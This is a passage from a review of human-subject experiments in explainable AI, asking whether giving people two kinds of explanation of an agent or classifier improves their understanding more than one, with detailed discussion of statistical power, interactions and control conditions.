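Another way to choose a second explanation is to find out what people still want to know. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) recorded 20 StarCraft players as they watched a 16-minute replay in pairs and tried to understand a player presented as an AI. The player was actually a human professional, because the researchers had failed to find an AI that played well enough. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected questions from 15 people about three plans made by an automated planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

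| Type of question | StarCraft replay | Automated plans |
|---|---|---|
| What | 148 | 6 |
| Why or why not | 21 | 157 |
| How | 9 | 5 |
| Other | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 202 | 168 |

Why and why-not questions made up 10% of all questions in one study and 93% in the other. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers classified the questions. Krarup and colleagues classified them by question word, while Penney and colleagues classified them by meaning and so counted "What was the point of that?" as a why question.

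Most of the gap probably comes from the different situations participants were in. A StarCraft replay changes constantly, and viewers have to click on buildings or move around the map to see much of the information. The players asked what units a side was producing, when it had started a building or what was happening in a corner of the map. They couldn't ask why the AI had done something they hadn't noticed. About half of their why and why-not questions came after they saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. Krarup and colleagues, by contrast, studied people who already knew the planner's model of the problem well.

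The StarCraft totals also depend heavily on two of the ten pairs, who asked 140 of the 202 questions. One of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 "why" and "why not" questions. But professional commentators provide some support for the pattern. In two other matches, 54% and 48% of their explanations answered "what" questions.

The planning questions confirm that people usually have a foil in mind. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of the 168 questions as contrastive questions about a particular decision. In 75 of these, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out, in 35 why it used one action rather than another, and in 17 why it left an action out. The remaining 24 were about the order or timing of actions.

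Their system answers such a question by producing the plan the user seems to have expected:

1. The user asks, for example, why the plan uses action A rather than action B.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint, such as "use B here".
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem and solves the problem again.
4. The user compares the new plan with the original and can ask another question.

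A single exchange of this kind answers a why question and a why-not question together, because the comparison shows what the planner gained by choosing A and what it would have lost by choosing B. It is hard to say whether this is one explanation or two, so an experimenter comparing one answer with two would have to split it artificially.

For StarCraft viewers, adding a why-not answer to a why answer may be less useful than adding an account of what has just happened. But how often people ask a question is only a rough guide to how much they would learn from the answer, because someone with a mistaken theory about an agent may never ask the question that would expose the mistake.

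### Systems that answer several types of question

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built a system that lets users ask when certain agents in a team do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, or what they do next. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, so the order of tasks can vary, and the answers separate what must happen from what may happen. For example, a user might learn that robots 2 and 4 can do task C only after someone completes task A, and that they may also need task B to be completed first.

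The researchers tested the answers on 21 people, using a search-and-rescue mission with four robots. Each person answered 12 questions of three types. For each type, two questions came with the new explanations and two with explanations from an older method adapted to teams. Participants did significantly better with the new explanations on every type, by more than two standard deviations.

Although everyone saw three types of explanation, the experiment provides no evidence about the value of having more than one. Participants answered a when question after reading a when answer, a why-not question after reading a why-not answer, and so on. To measure what a why-not answer adds, a researcher would have to ask the same question, q, under two conditions and calculate

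score(q, with when and why-not answers) − score(q, with the when answer only)

Boggess and colleagues did not measure either of these scores for a shared question. Suppose people get 90% of the when questions right and 80% of the why-not questions. The second score could be lower because why-not answers are less helpful or because why-not questions are harder. We can't tell from either score, or from their average, how well people would have done on either question with both answers.

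The scores may also be weak evidence about participants' mental models. One explanation listed the tasks that would follow after robot 2 checked the stairs and those that might follow, and the question below it asked which tasks could follow. A careful reader could copy the answer without forming any mental model of how the robots work, which was not possible in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. The older method did not list tasks that only might follow, so its readers were likely to miss some.

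(The same paper reports that summaries of the team's overall plan helped 20 other people. It did not test the summaries and the answers together.)

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets users build their own queries about a simulated car by choosing a starting situation, an end situation and a condition from menus. For instance, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and stay behind some car throughout. The program translates the query into a logical formula, searches a library of recorded drives and plays the clips that match. The clips show what the car does in those circumstances, and the user has to work out why.

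Forty people without training in AI learned to match queries with clips and descriptions. They answered four of the six test questions correctly about 90% of the time. In a second study, 13 people who had taken a course in AI looked for a fault in a car that drove normally until a particular event changed its behaviour. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched behaviour summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS.

In the main task, participants watched two clips in which the car began trying to hit other cars, and guessed the trigger. They then used their system to check the guess. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised it, and four of the six improved their score. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user made a revision, and her score fell. (The paper also states that three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer, which is hard to reconcile with a single revision.)

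ASQ-IT users showed more improvement than HIGHLIGHTS users, but they also had more room to improve. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users guessed the right trigger from the first two clips, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The study suggests that users who can choose what to look at are better able to test their ideas, but with only 13 participants it can't establish much more.

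The experiment compared two ways of exploring an agent but had no group that used both. Amitai, Avni and Amir suggest adding other explanations to ASQ-IT, so that users could switch between ready-made explanations and their own queries. The ready-made ones could help users decide what to ask about. This combination would be more promising than two answers about the same decision, because each part would do something the other cannot.

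### The closest experiments to a direct test

A short search found no experiment that compared people who received no answers, one type of answer or two types about an agent they watched in a game, a planning task or a robot's environment. Several experiments make part of that comparison.

One kind of explanation can be much better than none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested explanations that show how the world would have had to differ for the agent to act as the user wanted, which is close to a how-to answer. Participants had to work out the cause of an agent's problem and state it by combining words from lists of objects and verbs.

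| Cause of the problem | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |

All three differences were significant. The percentages and odds ratios are consistent with groups of 37 and 33 people, so the first row represents 10 correct answers against 1. Even with the explanation, nearly three-quarters of people failed to find the cause in that row. A second explanation could have improved accuracy a lot there, but much less for the object that had moved.

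Alshehri and colleagues compared giving people both why and why-not answers with giving them neither. Sixty-five people watched six clips of the game Sokoban and predicted the player's goal, gaining a point for each correct prediction and losing one for each error. Everyone saw the goal that the AI system had inferred, and about half also saw both answers. This group scored significantly higher (p = .03). No group saw only one answer, so the difference could come from the why answer, the why-not answer or both. Because participants were predicting what the player would do, a better score could mean that they understood the AI system's reasoning, or only that the explanations drew their attention to a revealing move.

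In a further experiment, 280 people judged where ships were heading and whether they were fishing illegally. One group worked alone and another saw the AI system's conclusions. A third group also received why and why-not answers, and a fourth received all of this plus counterfactual explanations. This design is well suited to testing whether counterfactuals improve decisions for people who already have an explanation. It can't separate the effects of the why and why-not answers, because both groups that received explanations got both. Alshehri and colleagues report that their explanations led to better decisions than the baselines. This supports giving explanations but doesn't show that giving more of them is better.

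*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) comes closer to testing whether combining parts of an answer improves understanding. The study varied three features of explanations for a robot's route. Two of them, responsibility and constrictiveness, were ways of justifying an action, and each improved understanding. The third, selectiveness, which meant explaining only the most critical points on the route, reduced it. An explanation with all three features did not improve understanding as the researchers had predicted.

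The three features were parts of one contrastive answer, not answers to different questions. Selectiveness also removes information, so people who received the full combination saw both kinds of justification for fewer points on the route. The combination's disappointing result therefore doesn't show that the two justifications interfered. Testing that would have required a group that received both justifications for every point.

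## Combined explanations of robots, classifiers and language models

A second explanation might help more, or less, for other AI systems than it does for agents in games and on simulated roads. Researchers have compared combined explanations with the individual ones for a robot and for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The combination did not clearly beat the best single explanation in either case.

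### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed robot to open medicine bottles, including some with safety caps that open only after a push or a pinch. The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Two programs jointly chose its actions. The symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as approach, grasp, push, twist and pull. The haptic model suggested the next action based on the forces on the robot's gripper. The robot succeeded significantly more often with both programs than with either alone.

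The researchers turned each program into an explanation. A symbolic panel showed the planner's decisions step by step while the robot moved. A haptic panel showed the gripper's palm, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force. The researchers also wrote a short text, shown after the video, explaining why the robot had succeeded or failed.

Students were randomly assigned to five groups, and the analysis covered 150 students, 30 in each group. They all watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once, with or without an explanation beside the video. They then watched a new video with no explanation, which stopped after each action so that they could choose the robot's next action from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Participants could not copy answers from an explanation on the screen, as they could in the study by Boggess and colleagues.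 The averages come from *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019).

| Group | Condition | Correct predictions | Trust rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Behaviour-only | 48.1% | 71.7 |
| Haptic panel | Single-explanation | 54.1% | 75.7 |
| Text summary | Single-explanation | 59.3% | 70.1 |
| Symbolic panel | Single-explanation | 64.1% | 81.9 |
| Both panels | Combined | 64.4% | 82.6 |

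Compared with no explanation, the symbolic panel alone raised the prediction score by 16 points (p = .004) and the text summary by 11 (p = .036). Adding the haptic panel to the symbolic one raised the score by only another 0.3 points. Judging by the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −11 to +11 points, so the second panel could have helped or hurt a fair amount without the experiment detecting it. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

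The panels' separate effects add up to 22 points, but the panels added 16 points when shown together. The interaction is therefore about −6 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so it could easily be zero.

The test probably favoured the symbolic panel, which showed sequences of actions, because students had to name the robot's next action. Forces were less useful to them for this task than they were to the robot, whose haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the pinch cap. The haptic panel might have added more if the researchers had asked why the robot failed to open a cap.

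Edmonds and colleagues also excluded 13 students who failed a test of whether they understood the haptic panel. If only the groups that saw the panel took this test, only those groups lost weaker participants, which would make the panel look more useful than it is.

Edmonds and colleagues treat trust ratings and predictions of the robot's behavior as two kinds of trust, but only the predictions can be right or wrong. Everyone had seen the same success and the same failure, so a higher trust rating was no more accurate than a lower one. People who read the text summary predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than people without an explanation, yet they gave the robot the lowest average trust rating. The symbolic panel alone and the two panels together both raised trust significantly, and their ratings differed by less than a point.

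### Four explanations of a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier. One of their classifiers judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative. The other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a record of personal details. They compared four methods:

- LIME approximates the classifier near one input with a weighted sum, and lists the most important features with their weights.
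- Anchor gives a rule under which the classifier very probably makes the same prediction.
- The prototype method shows the most similar case among those the model has learned to use for comparison.
- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.

A fifth condition, the composite, combined all four methods. Hase and Bansal expected them to complement one another because they explain the classifier in very different ways.

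The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, they studied 16 examples of the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the other test, they predicted how the classifier would respond to an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its response to the original input. The table shows the change in accuracy across both tests, in percentage points.

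| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain for income was significant (p = .014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method significantly improved predictions about altered inputs, by 9.5 points, while the composite's 7.4-point gain was not significant. These results are limited evidence that one explanation can be better than none. The evidence is weaker still because participants saw the material again with the explanations, and the extra study could have caused some of the improvement. This doesn't bias comparisons between explanations, since every group saw the material again.

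The composite was 0.1 points ahead of the best single method for film reviews and 11 points behind it for income. If the groups are independent, the published intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from −15 to +15 points for film reviews and from −25 to +3 for income.

Comparing the composite with the best of the four methods also puts it at a slight disadvantage, because the highest of four noisy results is probably too high by chance. The composite scored 2.7 points above the average of the four for film reviews and 5.5 points below it for income. Its parts also differed slightly from the separate methods, because Hase and Bansal cut the decision boundary explanation to its last step and froze part of the prototype model so that it would reflect the original classifier.

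One item suggests why four explanations may be no better than one. The classifier had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its rating after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The rating changed to negative, but only seven of 13 answers were right after participants had seen explanations. Anchor's rule depended on "bittersweet", which was no longer in the review. LIME gave five words tiny weights. The prototype method showed a similar review without marking any important words, and the decision boundary method changed the prediction with a different set of edits. Even all four explanations together would not have shown which words the positive rating depended on.

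### More complete or more truthful

An older and much smaller study was more encouraging about giving people more information. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguished explanations that are less complete, because they leave out parts of the system, from those that are less sound, because they describe the system inaccurately, often by simplifying it.

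Researchers built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations and received explanations on paper.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Overview of the process | Confidence figure | Similar listeners shown | Participants |
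|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | Yes | Yes | 15 | 4 |
| Medium | Medium | One approximate tree | No | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | No | No | 5 | 4 |
| Low | High | A single feature | Yes | Yes | 15 | 4 |

All four groups also received a list of the song features the recommender could use. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

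Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations. The group that saw the same real trees but less of everything else had some of the lowest scores. The fullest version apparently did not overload people, although the researchers had expected it to. Anderson and colleagues later suspected that their own combined condition had overloaded people.

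With so few people, this result could be luck. If the explanations made no difference, a particular group of four would take at least three of the top four places about one time in 45, and some group would do so about one time in eight. The second figure is fairer because the researchers had not expected this group to win. The scores also included remarks people made during the session, when they could consult the sheets, and people with fuller explanations had more correct facts to repeat.

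The confidence figure does not seem to have been useful, since only two people mentioned it, once each. The overview seemed more useful. Half of the people who referred to it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation.

Kulesza and colleagues also suspected that the complicated trees drew attention away from the overview. People who saw the real trees viewed the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those who saw a single feature. But one of the two groups with real trees never received the overview. If the average includes that group, people who had both the real trees and the overview viewed the overview about 1.6 times, and the averages no longer suggest that the trees distracted them.

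The study had no group without explanations, so it provides no evidence on whether one kind of explanation is better than none. It provides only indirect evidence on whether two kinds are better than one, because even the least complete version contained three kinds of information.

### Rules, weights and the cost of thinking

Researchers have continued to compare weights, such as those LIME produces, with rules, such as those Anchor produces. *Rules or Weights?* reviews earlier comparisons and finds no consistent winner. In its own experiment, the rules took the form of a decision tree, and the weights were numbers by which to multiply each attribute of a wine or mushroom. The better explanation depended on the data. With the explanation on the screen, people predicted the classifier's output for mushrooms correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. For wine, when people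 had to predict from memory, they were correct 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with rules.

Each time people in this experiment's hybrid group saw an explanation, the program randomly showed either the rules or the weights, never both. They therefore learned from two kinds of explanation but had about half as many chances to study each. The experiment also had no group that never saw an explanation, since the trials without one came from people who saw explanations on other trials. It therefore cannot show whether one explanation is better than none, or whether two are better than one.

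It does offer a possible reason why a second explanation might go unused. The researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of how people choose between ways of reasoning. It gives each strategy s a value:

V(s) = U(s) − γT(s)

U(s) is the probability that the strategy leads to the right answer, T(s) is the time it takes, and γ is the penalty for each second. For wine, the model predicted that reasoning from the rules would take 9.1 seconds and reasoning from impressions of the weights would take 11.1. If, to use invented figures, the weights lead to the right answer 75% of the time and the rules 73%, using the weights adds 0.02 to the probability of being right but takes two more seconds. The rules are then the better choice for anyone whose γ is above 0.01.

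When the researchers simulated the hybrid group, CoXAM favoured the rules for wine, although the weights were slightly more accurate. Someone with two explanations might similarly rely on the quicker one and neglect the other. This would fit the behaviour of Anderson and colleagues' participants, who often imagined the reward bars but rarely the saliency maps. CoXAM's accuracy on this task correlated strongly with that of real people across the experiment's conditions (0.91). But a different model of how people choose could produce similar accuracy, so the match only modestly supports this account.

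### Explanations in conversation

A system can also offer several kinds of explanation and let users choose among them. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) reports that lay users understood a model's decisions better after a dialogue than after static explanations (p < .004). People who asked specific questions about individual attributes gained the most. Those given static explanations often left their predictions unchanged. Those who asked more may have been more motivated, so their questions did not necessarily cause the gain.

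*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 245 people access to five kinds of explanation for an AI system's advice on loan applications. Each person used either a dashboard, one of two menu-driven chatbots, or a chatbot that answered typed questions and was built on GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's best. Another 61 people received the advice without explanations.

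The researchers measured understanding objectively by asking participants which three details of the application had most influenced their decision. They compared the answers with a ranking by SHAP, one of the five explanation methods, which estimates how much each detail contributed to the AI's output. Users of the menu-driven chatbots did not score significantly better than users of the dashboard. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than all three other groups with explanations, even though it consulted SHAP more often than users of the other chatbots did.

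This score is an imperfect measure of understanding, because the question was about the participant's own decision. Someone who understood the AI's reasoning but disagreed with it would score badly. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

The explanations made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. In these cases, participants who were right at first kept their answer an average of 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

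Neither study shows whether two kinds of explanation are better than one. The first compared a dialogue with static explanations. In the second, He and colleagues gave everyone who received explanations access to all five kinds, and did not compare their understanding scores with those of people who had no explanation. Their results do suggest that offering more kinds of explanation, in a more natural conversation, does not guarantee better understanding.

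### Predicting a language model

Researchers can test the reasons a language model gives for its answers in the same way that Hase and Bansal tested explanations of classifiers. The researchers show someone a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then ask how the model would respond to an altered question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises several studies that extend this approach to language models. In one of them, Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones. This finding helps show whether one explanation is better than none, but not what a second would add.

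An agent with reward bars chooses its action by their sum, whereas a language model's stated reasons are more text that it generates, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what produced the answer. People can still use the stated reasons to predict the model if its later answers are consistent with them. If those answers are inconsistent, a convincing explanation could make people's predictions worse.

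Explanations are also harder to test when the language model is strong. If a model answered 95% of questions correctly, for example, a person who knew the subject could predict 95% of its answers without reading any explanation, which would leave almost no room for improvement. Hase and Bansal addressed this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who always predicted the correct answer would be right only half the time.

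The same difficulty can arise when researchers use a language model in place of human participants. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator could have predicted the answer without the explanation, its success is poor evidence that the explanation would help a person.

An experiment could show one group of people a model's past answers, a second group its stated reasons, and a third group both. Comparing the first group with the third would test one explanation against none, because the past answers are the model's behaviour, not an explanation of it. Testing two explanations against one would require another kind, such as highlighting the words in each question that most affected the answer. One group would see the past answers with the highlighting, and another would also see the stated reasons.

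## What these experiments can and cannot establish

Anderson and colleagues accurately report that only people given both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group. Comparing each group with the control group cannot establish which of those groups did better, so this result does not show that two explanations are better than one, though it is easy to misread it that way.

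### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Two results can fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold and hardly differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a result at p = .005, which researchers usually treat as very strong evidence, with one at p = .2, which almost nobody would call significant. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of its chance error. The first result is 2.81 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.28, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart.

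If the results came from two separate experiments, chance would affect both, and their difference would have a standard error √2 times as large. The gap would shrink to 1.08 standard errors, with a p-value of about .28. Groups in the same experiment usually share a control group, whose average cancels out:

(both − none) − (one − none) = both − one

A combined-explanation group that differs from the control group at p = .005 would not differ significantly from a single-explanation group that differs from the control group at p = .2. If all the groups are the same size, the difference between the two explanation groups has the same standard error as each comparison with the control group, so they are 1.53 standard errors apart and p is about .13.

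The same thing could happen with numbers like those of Anderson and colleagues. Suppose that reward bars really raise the description score by 15 points and that adding saliency maps to them makes no difference. With 31 people per group and a standard deviation of 31 points, in about one experiment in six the combined group would still differ significantly from the control group while the bars group would not.

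The remedy is to test the two groups against each other, as Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. Amitai and colleagues did this for their videos and bars. The mistake is common elsewhere. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those with a factorial design, which varies two things and tests the combinations. A decade later, it was just as common in neuroscience studies with sex as one of the factors.

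### Better than one, or more than the sum

To write the interaction as a formula, let N be the average score with no explanation, X and Y the averages with one explanation each, and B the average with both. Then

interaction = B − X − Y + N

Rearranging this gives

B − X = (Y − N) + interaction

For people who already have X, Y adds as much as it does on its own, plus the interaction. "Two are better than one" means B is higher than both X and Y. "Two are worth more than their sum" means the interaction is above zero. Either can be true without the other. The first three rows of this table are the invented patterns used earlier for bars and maps, and the fourth is new.

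| Pattern | None | Maps | Bars | Both | Gain over the better single explanation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 49 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 45 | 63 | 18 | +18 |
| C | 40 | 58 | 63 | 63 | 0 | −18 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 55 | 55 | 0 | +10 |

In pattern A, the pair is better than either part, although neither explanation makes the other more useful. In pattern D, the interaction is positive only because the maps mislead people who have nothing else, and people who have the bars don't need the maps. Amitai and colleagues' results resembled pattern A, since the combined group clearly beat both single-explanation groups with an interaction close to zero. Huber and colleagues' object scores resembled pattern D, since the estimated interaction was positive although adding maps to a good summary barely improved the scores.

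A designer deciding whether to show a second explanation needs to know how much better users understand the agent with both explanations than with the better one alone. A psychologist studying whether people use one explanation to make sense of the other would care more about the interaction, which is whether the effect of one explanation depends on the presence of the other.

Even a precisely measured interaction can be an artefact of the scoring. Suppose people get 50% of predictions right with no explanation and 80% with either one. With both, they can't exceed 100%, so the interaction is at most 100 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −10 points, even if the explanations don't overlap. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* reports a rule that an interaction smaller than both main effects (the average effect of each explanation, taken over people with and without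 the other) is uninterpretable, because it may only reflect scores not rising evenly with knowledge. By this rule, Amitai and colleagues' interaction of 0.08 would be uninterpretable even with thousands of participants, since the main effects were 0.15 for videos and 0.18 for bars.

### How many people an experiment needs

The power of a test is its chance of producing a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Anderson and colleagues had about 31 people per group, a standard deviation of about 31 points, and a gap of about 23 points between the combined group and the control group. Suppose each explanation really accounts for half the gap, so that the combined group is truly 11.5 points ahead of each single-explanation group. The chance of detecting that lead is easy to work out:

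1. The standard error of a difference between two group averages is 31 × √(2/31), or about 7.9 points.
2. The true lead is 11.5 / 7.9, or about 1.46 standard errors.
3. A significant result needs an observed lead of about 1.96 standard errors, so chance has to add at least 0.5 to the true lead. This happens about 30% of the time.

A direct test of two explanations against one would therefore have missed a real advantage of this size in about seven experiments out of ten. For 80% power, the true lead has to be 2.8 standard errors, which means reducing the standard error to 11.5 / 2.8, or about 4.1 points. The number of people required in each group is

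n = 2 × (31 / 4.1)² ≈ 115

With four groups, the experiment would need about 460 people instead of 124. It would need even more to have an 80% chance of showing that the two explanations together work better than each one alone, because two tests would have to succeed.

About 30 people per group were enough for Amitai and colleagues to detect a difference because their combined group led by 0.19 on a score with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Detecting a true lead that large, almost one standard deviation, would take fewer than 20 people per group. The lead in the calculation above is only 0.37 standard deviations. Smaller leads take more people to detect, and a second explanation may well add less than the first.

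Medical researchers have a similar problem with combinations of drugs. In simulations reported in *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, showing that both drugs contributed took eight times as many patients as showing that the combination worked, when each drug was responsible for at least 35% of the effect.

The interaction is harder to measure because it involves four averages, each with its own chance error. For the description scores, its standard error is

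31 × √(4/31) ≈ 11.1 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 22 points on either side of the estimate, almost as much as the 23-point gap. If Anderson and colleagues had estimated an interaction of zero, the interval would have included both +18 and −18, so they could not have distinguished explanations that work only together (pattern B) from explanations that make each other redundant (pattern C).

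*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that in an experiment with four equal groups, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's, so detecting it with the same power takes 4², or 16, times as many people. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the main effect of reward bars was about 14 points. An interaction of 7 points would have had about a 10% chance of reaching significance, and raising that chance to 80% would take around 2,500 people. A significant result would also mislead, because at 10% power the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

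The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect, an assumption that readers of the article disputed. The research-methods blog Data Colada instead considers a case where one factor cancels the effect of another, as would happen if saliency maps helped people without reward bars and did nothing for people with them. Detecting this takes at least twice as many people per group as detecting the effect of the maps alone. If the bars reduce the effect of the maps by 70% instead of removing it, it takes four times as many. According to *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, several authors have argued that many psychologists may not know how large these samples have to be.

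Small groups make it hard to show that a second explanation is useless. With two groups of 31 people, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either side of the observed difference, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large benefit. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 295 people per group.

### Two kinds of explanation, or just more explanation

Even in a large, direct comparison, a difference between groups may not come from combining explanations. In all three of the main experiments with reward bars, the groups differed in more than the kinds of explanation they received. Anderson and colleagues' combined group could look at more rows of saliency maps, Septon and colleagues' participants saw videos without the bars and stills with them, and Amitai and colleagues' combined group apparently saw bars for an additional action.

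Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend that a control condition match the experimental one in everything except the thing under test. For explanations, this means matching the content: the amount of material, its format and the time people spend on it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether saliency maps add anything to reward bars for a driving agent. Each of these groups would rule out a different reason for the combined group's lead:

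| Comparison group | What people see | What a lead over this group would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bars alone | The bars for each decision | That the maps add nothing |
| More bars | The same bars, and bars for a second, similar decision | That any extra material would help as much |
| Bars and filler | The same bars, and an empty sentence such as "the car chose the best action" | That people only felt better informed or paid more attention |

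A researcher can also match the total amount of explanation by showing the combined group bars for half the decisions and maps for the rest. *Rules or Weights?* used this kind of split for its hybrid group. The design tests whether seeing two kinds of explanation is better than getting more practice with one. It does not test whether adding a second kind helps users who already see the first for every decision.

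Experiments also differ in how much time they allow. If everyone gets ten minutes, the experiment tests which explanations help people most in that time, and people with two explanations have less time for each. If everyone takes as long as they like, it tests whether the second explanation can help at all, but a higher score may come from longer study. Recording the time sometimes shows whether it did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, people with explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario and people without them took 3.68, so longer study cannot explain why the first group did better.

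Fewer experiments use meaningless explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* used them in an experiment on learning chess. Participants tried up to ten practice puzzles, and a program recommended a move when they chose badly. One group received only the recommended move. A second group also received an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received the move with a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

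| Reason given | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

(The score was higher for people who solved a puzzle quickly and in few moves.)

During practice, people given empty reasons did significantly better than people given none (p = .024), so even an explanation without content can raise scores. On the test, people given useful reasons did significantly better than people given empty ones (p = .024) but not significantly better than people given none, so whether useful reasons showed a significant benefit depended on the control group.

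There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The analysis left out unfinished, slow and error-prone attempts, which cut the number of participants from 108 to 102 in the practice section and from 97 to 70 in the test, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The groups given reasons also had an interface that briefly blurred the rest of the screen whenever a message appeared. Finally, participants were learning chess tactics rather than how an agent decides.

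It isn't obvious what a meaningless saliency map would look like. A map taken from a different decision looks convincing but gives false information, so people who believe it may do worse than people with no map. A combined group that outperformed this control group might have done so only because it wasn't misled. A sentence with no information is less likely to mislead, but it takes much less effort to read than a map does.

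### Questions that suit one explanation

The choice of question can decide which explanation looks best. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, an agent failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen because the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something. Participants had to say what had changed. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots from it. The explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected its surroundings to look like, so they could answer largely by comparing the two pictures.

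Across the four scenarios, people with the extra pictures were right 65% of the time and people without them 27%, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the pictures help people find this kind of fault. It is weaker evidence about mental models, because nobody had to apply what they had learned to a new situation without the pictures. If the researchers had added reward bars, the answers could hardly have improved, and the study would have suggested that a second explanation was pointless.

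Septon and colleagues' preference question similarly favours reward bars, and asking users to name the agent's next action favours an explanation that lists sequences of actions, such as Edmonds and colleagues' symbolic panel. An experiment with only one question may therefore measure how well an explanation fits that question.

Describing an agent, predicting its actions and ranking its goals also require different knowledge. Take the car that receives 8 points for each step at high speed and 5 for each lane change. Suppose it can either make two lane changes and spend one step at high speed, for 10 + 8 = 18 points, or make no lane changes and spend two steps at high speed, for 16. The car chooses the first. Someone who knows that a step at high speed earns more than a lane change has ranked the car's goals correctly, but will predict the wrong action if they assume it always takes the faster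 course. To predict the car's actions, they need to know the sizes of the rewards and have an idea of how much of each reward an action will bring. Another person might predict correctly from a habit they have noticed, such as "it pulls out whenever there is a gap", without knowing what the car is rewarded for.

The data from Anderson and colleagues show signs of a split between describing the agent well and predicting it correctly. Experience with strategy games was associated with better descriptions among people who did not see reward bars, but it was at most weakly related to correct predictions in all four groups.

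Towers and colleagues asked people which of four goals an agent in Ms. Pacman had been trained for, instead of asking about their preferences or the agent's next action. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, in random order. Someone guessing has a 25% chance of getting each question right, so about five in 100 people who guessed would get at least three of four right.

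| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

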